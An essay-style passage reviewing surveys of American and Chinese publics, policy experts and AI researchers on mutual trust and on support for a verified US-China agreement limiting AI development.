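Abbe recommends that officials seek out evidence of what the other side thinks, because trying to imagine it can backfire. Polls can supply some of that evidence. A researcher could tell a random half of an American sample that more Chinese people favor shared leadership than favor dominance, then ask the whole sample about policy toward China. The researcher could run a similar experiment in China, telling participants in one group that only 22 percent of Americans wanted the United States to dominate.

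Corrections of this kind have worked between American parties. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported in 2022 that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated the other party's support for political violence. Telling them the real level reduced their own support for political violence.

The effect might well be weaker between countries. A Democrat who learns that most Republicans oppose violence has learned about the people she feared. But Xi would decide whether China keeps an AI agreement, and an American learns nothing directly about him from a poll showing that most Chinese people do not want dominance. She may also doubt the poll, because it is hard to ask political questions in China. The correction would help most if she had assumed that the Chinese public was pushing its leaders toward confrontation.

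### When distrust is accurate

Some of the suspicion on both sides could be correct. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes a greedy state, which wants more than security, from an insecure one. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by showing strength and resolve, but treating an insecure state that way can frighten it into the behavior the other side feared. Public opinion is little help in telling the two apart, because a government's aims can differ from what its people want. For example, two-thirds of Americans preferred shared world leadership in 2023, but the chip controls showed that Washington would not let China catch up in AI.

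The Chinese belief in containment is partly accurate, since those controls are meant to hold back Chinese technology that Washington considers dangerous. But seeing every American partner as a tool of Washington goes too far. APLN's *Loss and Containment* argues that Japan, South Korea and Australia are balancing against China largely for their own reasons, including China's coercive behavior. The American belief is harder to check because it concerns Beijing's ultimate goals, and Abbe cites scholars who dispute that China seeks global dominance.

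Ruth can judge an AI agreement without settling that dispute. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing would keep a limit on AI if it wants dominance, and an 80 percent chance if it mainly wants security. If she puts the chance that Beijing wants dominance at 83 percent, her overall estimate of compliance is 39 percent. If she puts it at 54 percent, her estimate is 53 percent. With the gains and losses assumed earlier, her estimate must be at least 75 percent for her to accept an agreement without inspections, and at least 33 percent for her to accept one with them. Both estimates fall between those thresholds, so in either case she should reject an agreement without inspections and accept one with them.

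## What policy experts and AI researchers say

American policy experts trust China about as little as the American public does, but they are less likely to rule trust out altogether and more likely to want negotiations. Surveys of Chinese experts are rarer and harder to interpret. There is even less evidence on AI researchers, because the main surveys of them focus on the technology and cover little about the other country.

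### Whom elite surveys reach

No list exists of all the people who influence US policy toward China, so researchers who want to survey them have to compile one. In 2012 the Pew Research Center and the Carnegie Endowment surveyed 305 American experts. They took most of the names from a commercial directory, then added retired officers quoted in news articles about China and scholars who had written on China and US security. Pew's report, *U.S. Public, Experts Differ on China Policies*, gives response rates of 40 percent for the scholars and 11 percent for government officials. The researchers contacted 91 members of Congress, and none completed the survey.

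Later surveys have had even lower response rates. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) emailed 7,841 people listed on the websites of 102 American think tanks and similar organizations. Only 495, or 6.3 percent, took the survey, and just 56 of those were Republicans or leaned Republican. The invitations came from a Carter Center address, which may have put off some conservatives.

Top decision-makers have good reasons to refuse surveys. A cabinet member's answer could leak, and the other government might read it as a change of policy. There are also too few of them to survey anonymously, since probably no more than a few dozen people in either capital would decide whether to sign an AI agreement. Researchers therefore survey former officials, think tank staff and professors instead. These people advise governments and sometimes join them, but their average opinion may not match that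 of those in office.

### Before the trade war

The 2012 U.S.-China Security Perceptions Project is a useful baseline because it asked the public and experts in both countries matching questions and asked directly about trust, which few later surveys have done. *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey* (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013) describes a Chinese sample of 2,597 urban adults and 358 elites. The American figures below come from Pew Research Center's *2012 U.S.-China Security Perceptions Project* (2012). The Chinese figures come from *Report on 2012 China-U.S. Security Perceptions Project* (2012), by the Research Center for Contemporary China (RCCC) at Peking University.

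| Group | Americans who said the US can trust China | Chinese who said China can trust the US |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 26% | 13% |
| Government officials | 26% | 15% |
| Retired officers (US), military scholars (China) | 31% | 19% |
| Business | 27% | 19% |
| Other scholars | 34% | 26% |
| News media | 31% | 16% |

In the five elite groups combined, 30 percent of American experts trusted China "a great deal" or "a fair amount," 4 points more than the American public. Sampling error could easily explain that gap. About 19 percent of Chinese experts trusted the United States to the same degree, 6 points more than the Chinese public, a somewhat clearer difference. Scholars were the most trusting group in both countries.

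The American public and the experts differed much more in how many had no trust at all. Twenty-nine percent of the public said the United States could trust China "not at all," compared with about 11 percent of the experts. Half of the public saw China's emergence as a world power as a major threat. So did 46 percent of retired officers, but no more than 31 percent of any other expert group. The difference in trust could matter for an agreement, because someone who trusts China a little may accept a limit with inspections, while someone with no trust may expect China to deceive the inspectors.

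Chinese officials stood out for their hostility. Among them, 27 percent (about 20 of 75) called the United States an enemy, while 2 percent of American officials (one of 54) said the same of China, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the Americans were serving in the national government, while most of the Chinese officials had retired from provincial or municipal posts. At a workshop on the results, several Chinese participants suggested that local officials deal most directly with internal security and so are quicker to see the United States as a danger to China's political system.

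Experts in both countries wanted closer ties more than their publics did. Among American officials, 81 percent called a strong relationship with China very important, compared with 55 percent of the public. In China, majorities of every elite group said this about relations with the United States, but only 37 percent of the public did. Since experts trusted the other country only slightly more than the public did, they probably had another reason for wanting closer ties, such as a clearer idea of the harm a conflict would do.

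Some workshop participants doubted that trust in general matters much. One American with government experience said negotiators achieve more when they stop dwelling on mutual trust and turn to specific problems. Others told Swaine and colleagues that low trust left relations vulnerable to a shock. American opinion of China fell steeply after 2018, which suggests this worry was justified.

### Seventy-nine China experts in December 2025

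The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank not to be confused with CISS at Tsinghua, surveyed former US officials and leading China experts online from December 1 to 18, 2025. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart et al., 2026) reports answers from 79 people, most of whom had more than 20 years of experience and knew Mandarin. Even if CSIS had picked them at random from a much larger group, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of 11 points.

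CSIS asked experts how China views the United States. About half said China sees a "strategic competitor," and almost as many said it sees an "adversary." Only 5 percent said it sees a normal partner, and none said it sees a close one. Experts who think China sees an adversary will probably expect China to treat an AI agreement as a way to gain an advantage.

CSIS also asked whether the two governments would keep the commitments that Trump and Xi had made in South Korea that October. This question came closer to measuring trust than almost any in the public polls, because it was about a particular agreement.

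- Just over half expected both governments to keep some commitments and fall short on others.
- 34 percent thought neither was likely to meet its commitments.
- 13 percent expected the United States to meet its commitments and China not to.
- Nobody expected China to meet its commitments and the United States not to.
- 3 percent felt confident that both would keep all of them. CSIS says this was one respondent, but one person out of 79 would be about 1 percent.

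So at most 3 percent of these American experts expected full compliance from China, and only about 16 percent expected it from their own government.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the doubts about China stem partly from the "phase one" trade deal, under which China bought only 58 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021. The shortfall is poor evidence of bad faith, though, because the pandemic disrupted trade within weeks of the signing.

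Partial compliance would do more damage to a limit on AI than to a trade deal. If China buys 58 percent of the goods it promised, American exporters still get most of the sales. But a government that secretly breaks a limit on AI training in just one of its ten data centers could gain most of the advantage the limit was meant to prevent.

The experts were also divided about US-China relations in 2026, with a third expecting more cooperation, a third more antagonism and a third little change. About 65 percent thought China's trade strategy had mixed offensive and defensive measures, 27 percent called it mainly offensive, and fewer than 10 percent called it mainly defensive.

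Their answers on Taiwan suggest that China could start a war if it misjudges US policy, a risk that has little to do with broken promises. Among the 79 respondents, 68 percent agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year earlier, and 77 percent thought Beijing believed that Washington might make concessions on its Taiwan policy. About 41 percent thought the risk of a war over Taiwan in the next three years had risen, and 24 percent thought it had fallen. All these answers predate the 2026 summits.

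### Party and profession

Experts' opinions differ widely by party, which an average does not show. The Chicago Council and the University of Texas survey "opinion leaders," who include officials, congressional staff, scholars, journalists and people who work for interest groups. Their 2020 survey had 927 respondents. *Divisions on US-China Policy*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, compares its results with those of a public poll from the same summer.

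| 2020 | China's rise is a critical threat: leaders | Critical threat: public | Limit China's power: leaders | Limit China's power: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 85% | 67% | 88% | 64% |
| Independents | 42% | 53% | 53% | 49% |
| Democrats | 45% | 47% | 44% | 36% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on the threat question was 40 points among leaders and 20 points among the public. One likely reason is that people who work in politics know their party's position better and have more to lose by departing from it.

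The survey of 471 leaders in 2024 found a similar split. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Republican Foreign Policy Experts Signal Strong Support for Taiwan*, report that 80 percent of Republican leaders and 46 percent of Democratic leaders called China's territorial ambitions a critical threat. Yet majorities of leaders in both parties wanted to both cooperate with China and limit its power, as appropriate, and most ordinary Americans prefer the same. Three in ten Republican leaders wanted only to limit China's power, and none wanted only to cooperate.

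Experts' opinions also vary with their jobs and specialties. For *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) worked with the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William and Mary to survey 1,270 American experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, respondents rated the threat to US interests from China's Belt and Road Initiative, which builds ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad.

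Former senior officials from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations rated the threat from China about one point higher than think tank researchers, academics and the public, whose ratings were all close to neutral. Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats in every group, but the gap was 1.05 points among the former officials and only 0.28 among the public. Security specialists felt more threatened than other experts, and East Asia specialists felt less threatened. A president who relied on Republican security specialists would therefore get advice from people who see China as a much greater threat than the average expert does.

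Lin and Ralston also tested whether statements from China could change these ratings. Respondents read that China's foreign minister had said concerns about the program in Africa were overstated. Most then read one of three reasons, chosen at random, while a control group read none.

- When the minister said China was waiving and restructuring African debt, think tank researchers' ratings of the threat fell by 0.50 points. This is a costly signal, because China would lose money by doing it.
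- When the minister said everyone could gain, including the United States, ratings fell by about half a point among Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists.
- When the minister said it was only fair to let China invest in Africa as the United States does, ratings rose by about 0.23 points among former officials and the public.

None of the three messages seemed to reassure the former officials. The fairness result is a problem for AI diplomacy because people in China expect their government to negotiate as an equal, and Americans may take a demand for equal treatment as a challenge. An offer to open a data center to inspectors might do more good than an appeal to fairness. But the experiment was about ports and railways, so people might react differently to a proposal on AI.

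TRIP polled 812 international relations scholars at American universities in April and May 2021. Kafura reports in *International Relations Scholars and the Public on US-China Policy* that 95 percent of them supported negotiating arms control agreements with China, compared with 75 percent of the public in 2020. In the same poll, 81 percent of the scholars wanted to ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China. At least 76 percent must therefore have supported both, wanting agreements with a country they would not trust with advanced technology.

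The scholars were more lenient on matters that affected their own work. Only 27 percent wanted to restrict scientific exchange with China, about half the share among the public, and 11 percent wanted to limit the number of Chinese students. Kafura points out that scholars would lose students and colleagues under such limits, so their answers may reflect their interests as well as their expertise.

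### Pressure to sound tough

Experts may also conceal what they think. Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, and 22 percent said yes. In 55 interviews, people in the field mostly described pressure to sound more hawkish, and some feared that others would think them naive or compromised. Many responded by framing their ideas in terms of threats to make them more persuasive, and one called the overall effect "hawkflation."

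To measure this, the survey included an experiment in which half the respondents had to enter their names and the others answered anonymously. Across the whole sample, entering a name made little difference. Among the 108 people who reported pressure, those who had to give their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to say that the United States must quickly contain it. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

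The evidence from this subgroup is weaker than the evidence from the experiment as a whole. The question about pressure came at the end, so having to give their names may have affected whether people reported pressure. More people also dropped out of the group that had to give names. Still, the interviews and the experiment both suggest that some experts exaggerate their hostility to China in public. This is a mild form of the preference falsification that researchers worry about in China, where an unacceptable answer can lead to much worse than a stalled career.

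In their anonymous answers, respondents were cold toward China but not especially confrontational. After weighting, only 3 percent wanted the president to declare a new Cold War, and 34 percent thought US security depended on rapid action to contain China. But 78 percent wanted the two governments to cooperate on issues of shared concern.

### Chinese scholars

Surveys of Chinese experts since 2018 are scarce. In summer 2012, the political scientists Feng and He surveyed scholars in Beijing who specialize in US-China relations. Almost half expected the United States to remain the dominant world power for another ten years. More than half said military issues in Asia, such as the South China Sea, were the most difficult problem between the two countries.

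The same researchers and a colleague then surveyed international relations scholars at an annual conference in Beijing from 2014 to 2017. *How China Sees the World*, by Feng, He and Li, uses the four surveys to track scholars' opinions on China's power and its relations with the United States. Surveying the same conference each year makes the results easier to compare, although different people may have attended each time. The surveys ended before the trade war, so they don't cover scholars' reactions to the tariffs or the chip controls.

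Scholars in China also have less freedom than American ones to say what they think. Stevens explains in *Chinese scholarly perspectives on the US-promoted Indo-Pacific concept and strategy* that Chinese scholars work within limits set by the party's propaganda system, and that many think tank staff are tied directly to a ministry or agency. Their published opinions are therefore a poor guide to what they privately think, though a better one to which policies the party might consider.

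Czin and Matthias studied what China's leaders, state media and foreign policy analysts have said about American power. They found a lasting belief that the United States is declining but dangerous. Until recently, this belief seems to have led officials to think that China's position would improve with time. Its effect on an AI agreement is hard to predict. A government that expects to overtake its rival can be patient, but it also has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the rival's lead.

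### Whether experts trust less than the public

Joshua Kertzer, one of the researchers behind the perspective-taking experiment in the United States and China, tested political scientists' long-held assumption that experts think about foreign policy differently from everyone else. His 2022 review covered studies that had run the same experiment on both elites and ordinary citizens, and compared how much the treatment changed each group's answers. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that the difference between the groups was statistically significant in only 19 of his 162 comparisons. That result held up in many of the replication's robustness tests.

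Kertzer also found that elites and the public hold similar foreign policy attitudes once the comparison accounts for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many of the gaps come from "basic compositional differences", not expertise. Experts may therefore differ from the public mainly because they are more often men, graduates or members of one party.

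The survey by Cerny and Truex shows how much this can matter. Respondents who leaned Democratic gave China an average of 36 out of 100, and those who leaned Republican gave it 23. An even split between the two groups would produce an average of about 29. But Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by more than six to one, which would raise the average to about 34, a 5-point difference due entirely to who answered.

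Experts and the public rate China about the same on the thermometer. The experts' weighted average was 33 in 2023, while the public's average in the Chicago Council's polls was 32 in 2022 and 26 in 2024. During the first Trump administration, Friedhoff's *Elite-Public Gap on China May be Decreasing* found that elites had seen China as more of a threat than the public did, but that the gap was starting to shrink. In 2012, the public had seen China as more of a threat than elites did. So there is no good evidence that expertise by itself makes Americans more or less trusting of China.

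Experts and the public disagree more about how to deal with China. In CSIS's *Mapping the future of U.S. China Policy*, also from the first Trump administration, 71 percent of "thought leaders" but only 42 percent of the public believed the administration's approach to China's economic policies had hurt the US economy without changing China for the better. Experts also think the public is more isolationist than it is, according to *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025).

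### AI researchers in 2019

AI researchers would have to design the tests and inspections for an agreement, even though they would not negotiate it. Governments would also rely on some of them to judge whether the other side was cheating.

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports answers from 524 researchers, 17 percent of those invited. The researchers rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest. They trusted international and scientific organizations most, and most Western technology companies a moderate amount. They had little trust in Chinese technology companies, Facebook or national militaries.

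The researchers were also wary of the US military, so their answers did not reflect distrust of China alone. In a 2018 poll, by contrast, the American public ranked the US military among the institutions it trusted most with AI. Researchers who took their first degree in China tended to trust Chinese institutions more than researchers educated in the United States did. Most respondents worked in North America or Europe, so the low average for Chinese companies largely reflects the views of researchers working in the West.

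The survey did not measure trust between states. A researcher might think that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, puts profit and censorship ahead of the public interest, but still expect Beijing to keep an agreement with Washington. The answers are also seven years old and predate ChatGPT, the American chip controls and the two governments' talks on AI.

### Newer surveys of AI researchers

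In fall 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace than the current one, and 38 percent chose a faster one. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. This assumption resembles reciprocal restraint, but it removes the hardest problem in a real agreement, which is that someone might cheat.

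In a survey for the 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society based in the United States, about 70 percent of the 475 respondents opposed a proposal to halt research aimed at artificial general intelligence until it could be fully controlled. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The proposal did not specify whether every country would stop. Some respondents may have opposed it because they thought a rival would continue, and others because they saw no need to stop.

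In China in 2021, Yi Zeng and Kang Sun surveyed a group that included AI scholars and students on whether people can and should develop "strong" AI, with abilities like a human's. The survey was about the technology, not American intentions.

None of these results measures whether AI researchers in either country expect the other to keep an AI agreement. A better survey would ask researchers in both countries how likely the other government is to obey a limit on the computing power used to train AI models. A random half would read that inspectors could visit data centers, and the rest would read about the same limit without inspections. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much researchers think inspections could make up for a lack of trust.

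Anyone running such a survey would also have to decide who counts as a Chinese or an American researcher. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and many of them worked in the United States. Their answers might depend on where they grew up, where they work now, or whether they fear trouble for their relatives or with a visa. Grouping researchers only by employer would hide these differences.

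### Joint statements by scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly called for limits on AI several times. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, agreed on "red lines" for AI. For example, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, American and Chinese scientists also called for research on how to verify that states keep their AI commitments.

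These statements show that some prominent researchers in both countries can agree on specific dangers. The signatories do not necessarily trust each other's governments, and the call for verification suggests that they would not want to rely on promises alone. The statements also do not show what most AI researchers think, because the organizers chose whom to invite, people who already favored cooperation were probably more likely to accept, and the published lists leave out anyone who declined to sign.

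## Public opinion on an AI agreement with the rival

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and they still favor caution when a pollster mentions China. Support for caution is weaker when pollsters say that the United States might lose its lead. Republican voters strongly support Trump negotiating with Beijing on AI, but very few Americans have much trust that China would comply. Pollsters have published far less about what people in China think on these questions.

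People who cite the polls often confuse four questions:

- Should the United States slow AI down even if China does not?
- Should it slow down if China does too?
- Should it talk to China about AI?
- Would China keep an agreement?

Ruth, the imaginary American from earlier, might oppose slowing down alone because she thinks it would give China the lead, but want both countries to slow down together. She might also favor talks to arrange this, yet expect China to cheat unless inspectors could catch it. A pollster who asked her only about slowing down alone would count her as a supporter of the AI race, while one who asked only about talks would count her as a supporter of an agreement.

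### Worry about AI and about China's progress

The Associated Press and NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between September 24 and 28, 2026, around the time of Xi's state visit. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

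That majority does not seem to come from undecided people guessing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll in which 63 percent gave the same answer, although respondents could say they were not sure and 16 percent did. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn people away from the other two answers. "About right" got 19 percent in Pew's poll and 27 percent in AP-NORC's, while "too slow" got 2 percent in Pew's and 8 percent in AP-NORC's.

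Answers about catastrophe depend much more on the wording. In Politico's September poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, only 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was *likely* (reported in Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could be concerned about it, call it a real possibility and still say it is unlikely.

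Fear of AI doesn't always lead people to want an agreement. A Quinnipiac University poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Americans who are thinking of Chinese hackers may want the United States to stay ahead rather than make an agreement with China.

How important Americans say it is to stay ahead also depends on the question. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The table shows its result beside two others. The AP-NORC figures come from the AP's own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

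| Source | What respondents rated | Rated highly important |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, July 2025 | Keeping the US edge in high technology, as a goal for relations with China | 58% ("very") |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | The United States being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% ("extremely" or "very") |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | Competing with countries like China, as a government priority on AI | Just under half ("extremely" or "very") |
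| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control, as a government priority | About 80% ("extremely" or "very") |

The Chicago Council's question covers all high technology, including weapons and chips, so its 58 percent does not measure support for an AI race. Pew's 43 percent leaves out another 34 percent who called American leadership "somewhat" important. With them, the total is 77 percent, which may be why RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on 2,000 respondents, gives a much stronger impression of public enthusiasm.

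In Pew's poll, 54 percent of Republicans called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The age gap was wider: 56 percent of adults 65 and over said this, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. In the same poll, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was, while 18 percent said the two were about equal and 33 percent were not sure. People who think China is ahead may welcome a limit that stops it from pulling further away, or they may reject one that would make its lead permanent. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43 to 30 percent), though they care less about leading.

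### Slowing down alone

Most polls that pit safety against speed concern what the United States or its companies should do, and do not specify that China would slow down as well. Four of them show how much the stated price matters:

- Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll from that spring that presented the choice as one for companies.
- Fox News polled registered voters for Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
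- Change Research, a firm that polls mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Its head of product describes the results in Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
- Politico's September 2026 poll asked about slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity.

| Source | What respondents weighed | Result |
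|---|---|---|
| Axios | Creating AI slowly and getting it right, even if breakthroughs come later, or developing it quickly despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Balara | A careful approach to manage risks to the United States, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
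| Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind | Split |

The first two results are almost the same, although only Fox mentioned China, so naming China as a reason to hurry seems to make little difference by itself. But the careful option in the Fox poll did not mention that the United States might fall behind. The other two questions did, and support for caution was apparently lower, though the four polls had different samples and dates.

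Change Research still found a majority for stricter AI rules, while Politico found voters split over slowing down. Perhaps "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down, and some voters may doubt that safety rules would cost the United States its lead. Swartz reports that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead. In Politico's poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first.

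A poll by America's New Majority Project, chaired by former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, gives a better idea of how much an argument about China can change opinion, because it measured opinion before and after respondents heard about the threat from China. Support for fast AI development rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. Respondents heard no opposing argument, though they usually would in a real campaign, and two-thirds still did not choose fast development. The poll is undated but is from 2022 or later.

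Some headlines make voters sound more opposed to competition than they are. TIME reported an earlier AI Policy Institute poll in which a large majority doubted that the United States should race ahead "unconstrained by domestic regulations." Someone could reject that and still want to beat China with regulations in place. In a March 2025 Change Research poll of 2,299 voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also supported keeping the lead and slowing China's AI development.

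### Slowing down if China does too

A limit that bound both countries would suit those voters better, because it would also slow China. But pollsters have published little on whether Americans would support one, and we cannot infer this from polls about the United States slowing down alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 of 100 voters would slow AI down whatever China did, 20 would do so if China promised to do the same, 15 would do so only if inspectors could check, and 20 would refuse in any case. If a poll asked about slowing down and perhaps falling behind, 45 would be in favor and 55 against, but 80 would favor an inspected agreement. The 80 includes everyone willing to slow down alone, which may be too generous, since some people who want American rules may object to negotiating them with Beijing.

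The closest experiment on AI dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. They reported the results in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read the case for outpacing China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and the rest read nothing more. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if that made the race worse, and cooperating with China even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

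On average, Americans weakly agreed with both policies, and whether a person agreed with one was almost unrelated to whether they agreed with the other. Only those who had read about the dangers clearly preferred cooperation. They were also more likely to see the two policies as conflicting, so the warning seems to have made people notice a trade-off they would otherwise have missed. But the experiment did not vary whether China would reciprocate or whether anyone could verify that it had.

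Researchers have varied those terms in experiments on climate agreements. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany different versions of a global agreement. Support was higher when more countries took part and when a country that missed its target paid a small penalty. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little enthusiasm in 26 countries for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same, but considerable support for sanctions against polluters, especially those violating a treaty. Conditions probably matter more for an AI agreement, because a country could gain much more by secretly breaking a limit on AI than by secretly burning coal.

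Pollsters could test this by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for AI researchers, in which only some respondents read about inspections. They would ask people whether they support the limit, and add a third group who read that only the United States would limit itself. With 700 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 5 percentage points.

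### Talking to China

Support for talks appears to be high even among Republicans, at least when the question names Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, paid for a poll of 750 Republican voters in May 2026, the month of Trump's trip to Beijing. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 47 percent strongly supported Trump "negotiating this kind of agreement with China," 30 percent somewhat supported it, and only 9 percent opposed it. "This kind" refers to a particular agreement, so the result does not mean that 77 percent would support negotiating an agreement regardless of its terms.

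Voters seemed much less willing when another pollster asked about cooperation in general. From May 15 to 18, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. They split 51 to 49 percent, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. If both polls represent Republican voters accurately, at least 37 percent of them want the United States to act independently but also want Trump to negotiate the agreement that ARI described.

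The wording of the questions helps explain the difference. "Other countries" may bring to mind the United Nations or the European Union, and coordination suggests that foreigners would have a say in American law. A deal that Trump negotiates sounds like something the president would control. ARI's question also let people support negotiations without giving anything up, while Fox's made them choose. ARI could measure the effect of Trump's name by leaving it out for half the sample.

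In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of July 2025, before this year's summits, only 23 percent of Republicans called working with China on common concerns a very important goal, compared with 66 percent of Democrats. But 58 percent of Republicans called avoiding a military conflict very important. An AI incident channel might therefore appeal to them more as a way to prevent a war than as a way to cooperate.

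Few Americans expect AI to bring the two countries closer. In February and March 2026, University of Pennsylvania researchers asked 1,330 people how AI would affect various parts of life and society over the next ten years, for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Five percent expected it to improve relations between the United States and China, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. People who expect AI to damage relations may consider talks either hopeless or urgent.

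### Expecting China to comply

Few polls have asked directly whether Americans trust China to comply with an agreement, and the results are discouraging. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, only 4 percent had "a great deal" of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. That figure understates trust because it leaves out people with a moderate amount, who might be satisfied with inspections, and because the question named the party, which Americans view much more negatively than they view the Chinese people. Still, if Republicans are no more trusting than other Americans, nearly all the Republicans who want Trump to negotiate must want it without a great deal of trust in China.

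Many Americans also think the Chinese Communist Party controls China's private companies. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 people in May whether private companies in China are separate from the military or whether the party controls both. Seventy percent said it controls both, including 76 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats. The question was about doing business with China, but the answer is also relevant to an AI agreement. A government with that much control could easily make its companies obey a limit. It could also hide military work in a commercial data center, so inspectors would need access to private companies as well as government laboratories.

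*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults that found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful AI systems. But people who support American inspectors in American data centers could still oppose Chinese ones, and Beijing is very unlikely to accept inspections of its own data centers if it can't inspect American ones.

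In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate the use of AI effectively. The countries included the United States, India, Japan, South Korea and ten in Europe, but not China. The median share who trusted each to do so was 53 percent for the EU, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. These figures give some idea of each power's reputation abroad, but they leave out Chinese views of the United States. They also measure trust in effective regulation rather than in honesty, so a Kenyan who thinks the United States regulates its own companies badly might still think it would keep a treaty with China.

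### A ban on superintelligence

Several groups have asked about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligence and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

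The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed Americans in fall 2025. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Half thought advanced AI was very likely to seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

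Support for a ban shrinks when people can choose something milder. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates for AI regulation, found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no rules (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) similarly reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

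People can also oppose what companies are doing without supporting a treaty. A treaty would bind Chinese companies too, which should attract voters who fear falling behind, but it would put off those who think Beijing would cheat. Advocates who cite the 58 percent as support for an international ban assume that the first group is larger.

### What people in China think about AI

Polls in China have mostly asked about AI itself, and they have found much more optimism than polls in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos's online panel in China, like others there, overrepresents educated city dwellers, so the true gap may be smaller.

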